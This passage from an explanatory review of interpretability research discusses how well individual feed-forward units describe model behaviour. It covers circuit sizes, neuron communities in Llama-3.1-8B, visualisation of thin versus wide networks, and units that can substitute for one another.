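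With an improved attribution method, about 200 feed-forward units came close to a perfect result on both tests and gave as sparse a description as the autoencoder features. With an older method, circuits made of feed-forward units were about 100 times smaller than those made of the coordinates of the feed-forward blocks' outputs. This fits the argument from the nonlinearity, because those outputs mix the units together.

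A single unit can also have a strong effect. Arora and colleagues asked a model 50 two-step questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Rescaling one unit's activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

These results are compatible with redundancy. The completeness test shows that no backup outside the circuit can preserve the behaviour, but units within it may still duplicate one another. The circuits can also be too large to understand easily. For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 units, from which the researchers hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions.

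It is also unclear how much of a language model's behaviour small groups of units can explain. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of units that are repeatedly influential together. Groups of at most 128 units explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for shuffled groups. The search may have missed many groups, so 10.3% is not an upper limit. The evidence so far supports units as a good description of some behaviours, but it doesn't settle whether they describe most behaviours well.

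### Visualizing units in thin and wide networks

Casper and colleagues tested whether wide networks, which have more prunable and redundant units, are harder to interpret. They used software to generate images that strongly activate a chosen unit, and compared eight random units per layer in a thin network with eight in a wide one. The wide ResNet18 had 16 times as many units per layer as the thin one, and the wide Inception-v3 had four times as many.

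The researchers used each image's total variation, the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, as a proxy for interpretability, treating lower values as more interpretable. They also applied the measure to the images' Fourier transforms, which describe an image by its spatial frequencies. The table counts the layers where the thin or wide network had clearly lower total variation, using a one-sided threshold of 2.5% in each direction.

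| Network and measure | Lower in thin network | Lower in wide network | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, pixels | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| ResNet18, frequencies | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Inception-v3, pixels | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Inception-v3, frequencies | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Chance alone would produce about 0.4 clear results in each direction across the 16 pixel comparisons, so some of the differences are probably real. But they go in both directions, and Casper and colleagues found no consistent trend across layers.

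Total variation is a weak proxy for interpretability because it measures how smooth an image is. A plain grey square would get the best possible score, while a recognizable picture of fur or striped fabric would get a poor one. With only eight units per network, a test at this threshold would also miss a difference of one standard deviation more than half the time.

A more basic problem is that the experiment compares thin networks with wide ones rather than redundant units with other units. Since the share of redundant units changed little with width in these networks, the experiment provides little evidence about redundancy. A more direct test would measure every unit's R² within one network and check whether people find the highly predictable units harder to describe.

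### Units that can substitute for one another

Shilov and colleagues examined one of their groups in detail: six units, each in a different layer, that help the model predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". They took 100 prompts on which the group had passed their tests and set almost all the other feed-forward units in those layers to zero. Then they tried all 64 combinations of keeping or zeroing the six units. The table shows the KL divergence from the original next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged.

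| Units kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Only the unit in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| The units in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| The units in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The layer-14 unit alone removes about 85% of the divergence, but the group works almost as well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", but it does not occur in every group. In a group of seven units that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

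Yavuz found a similar substitution with two-step questions in three small language models. One question, for example, requires a model to get from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. He copied the activations of 12 units from a question about only the first step, and in 28 of 32 cases the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as France, above the final one. In 17 of those 28 cases, either of two non-overlapping sets of units could cause the change.

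Neither result shows that the units are linearly redundant. The definition of redundancy compares activations within one layer, and the six units of the "an" group are each in a different layer. More importantly, units can have interchangeable effects even if their activations are unrelated.

Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and its score for the correct word starts 1 point below its score for the other. Two units each raise the correct word's score by 3 to 5 points, and the two amounts vary independently. The probability of the correct word is 27% with neither unit, about 95% with one and 99.9% with both. Either unit alone is nearly enough, because the probability cannot rise much further. But neither unit's activation helps predict the other's, so their R² is 0.

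Simple addition can also explain why separate sets of units can each change an answer. If each of 12 units shifts the margin by 0.5, any five of them can overturn a margin of 2, so two sets with no units in common can each do it. Overturning a margin of 4 takes nine units, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Yavuz found separate sets more often when the margin was below 4, in 13 of 15 cases compared with 4 of 13, though he chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results.

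The copies with outgoing weights of 5.5 and −4.5 are the opposite case, because their activations are identical but their effects are not interchangeable. To test whether the six units of the "an" group are also linearly related, a researcher would have to regress their activations on one another over many prompts, including prompts where the group has no effect.
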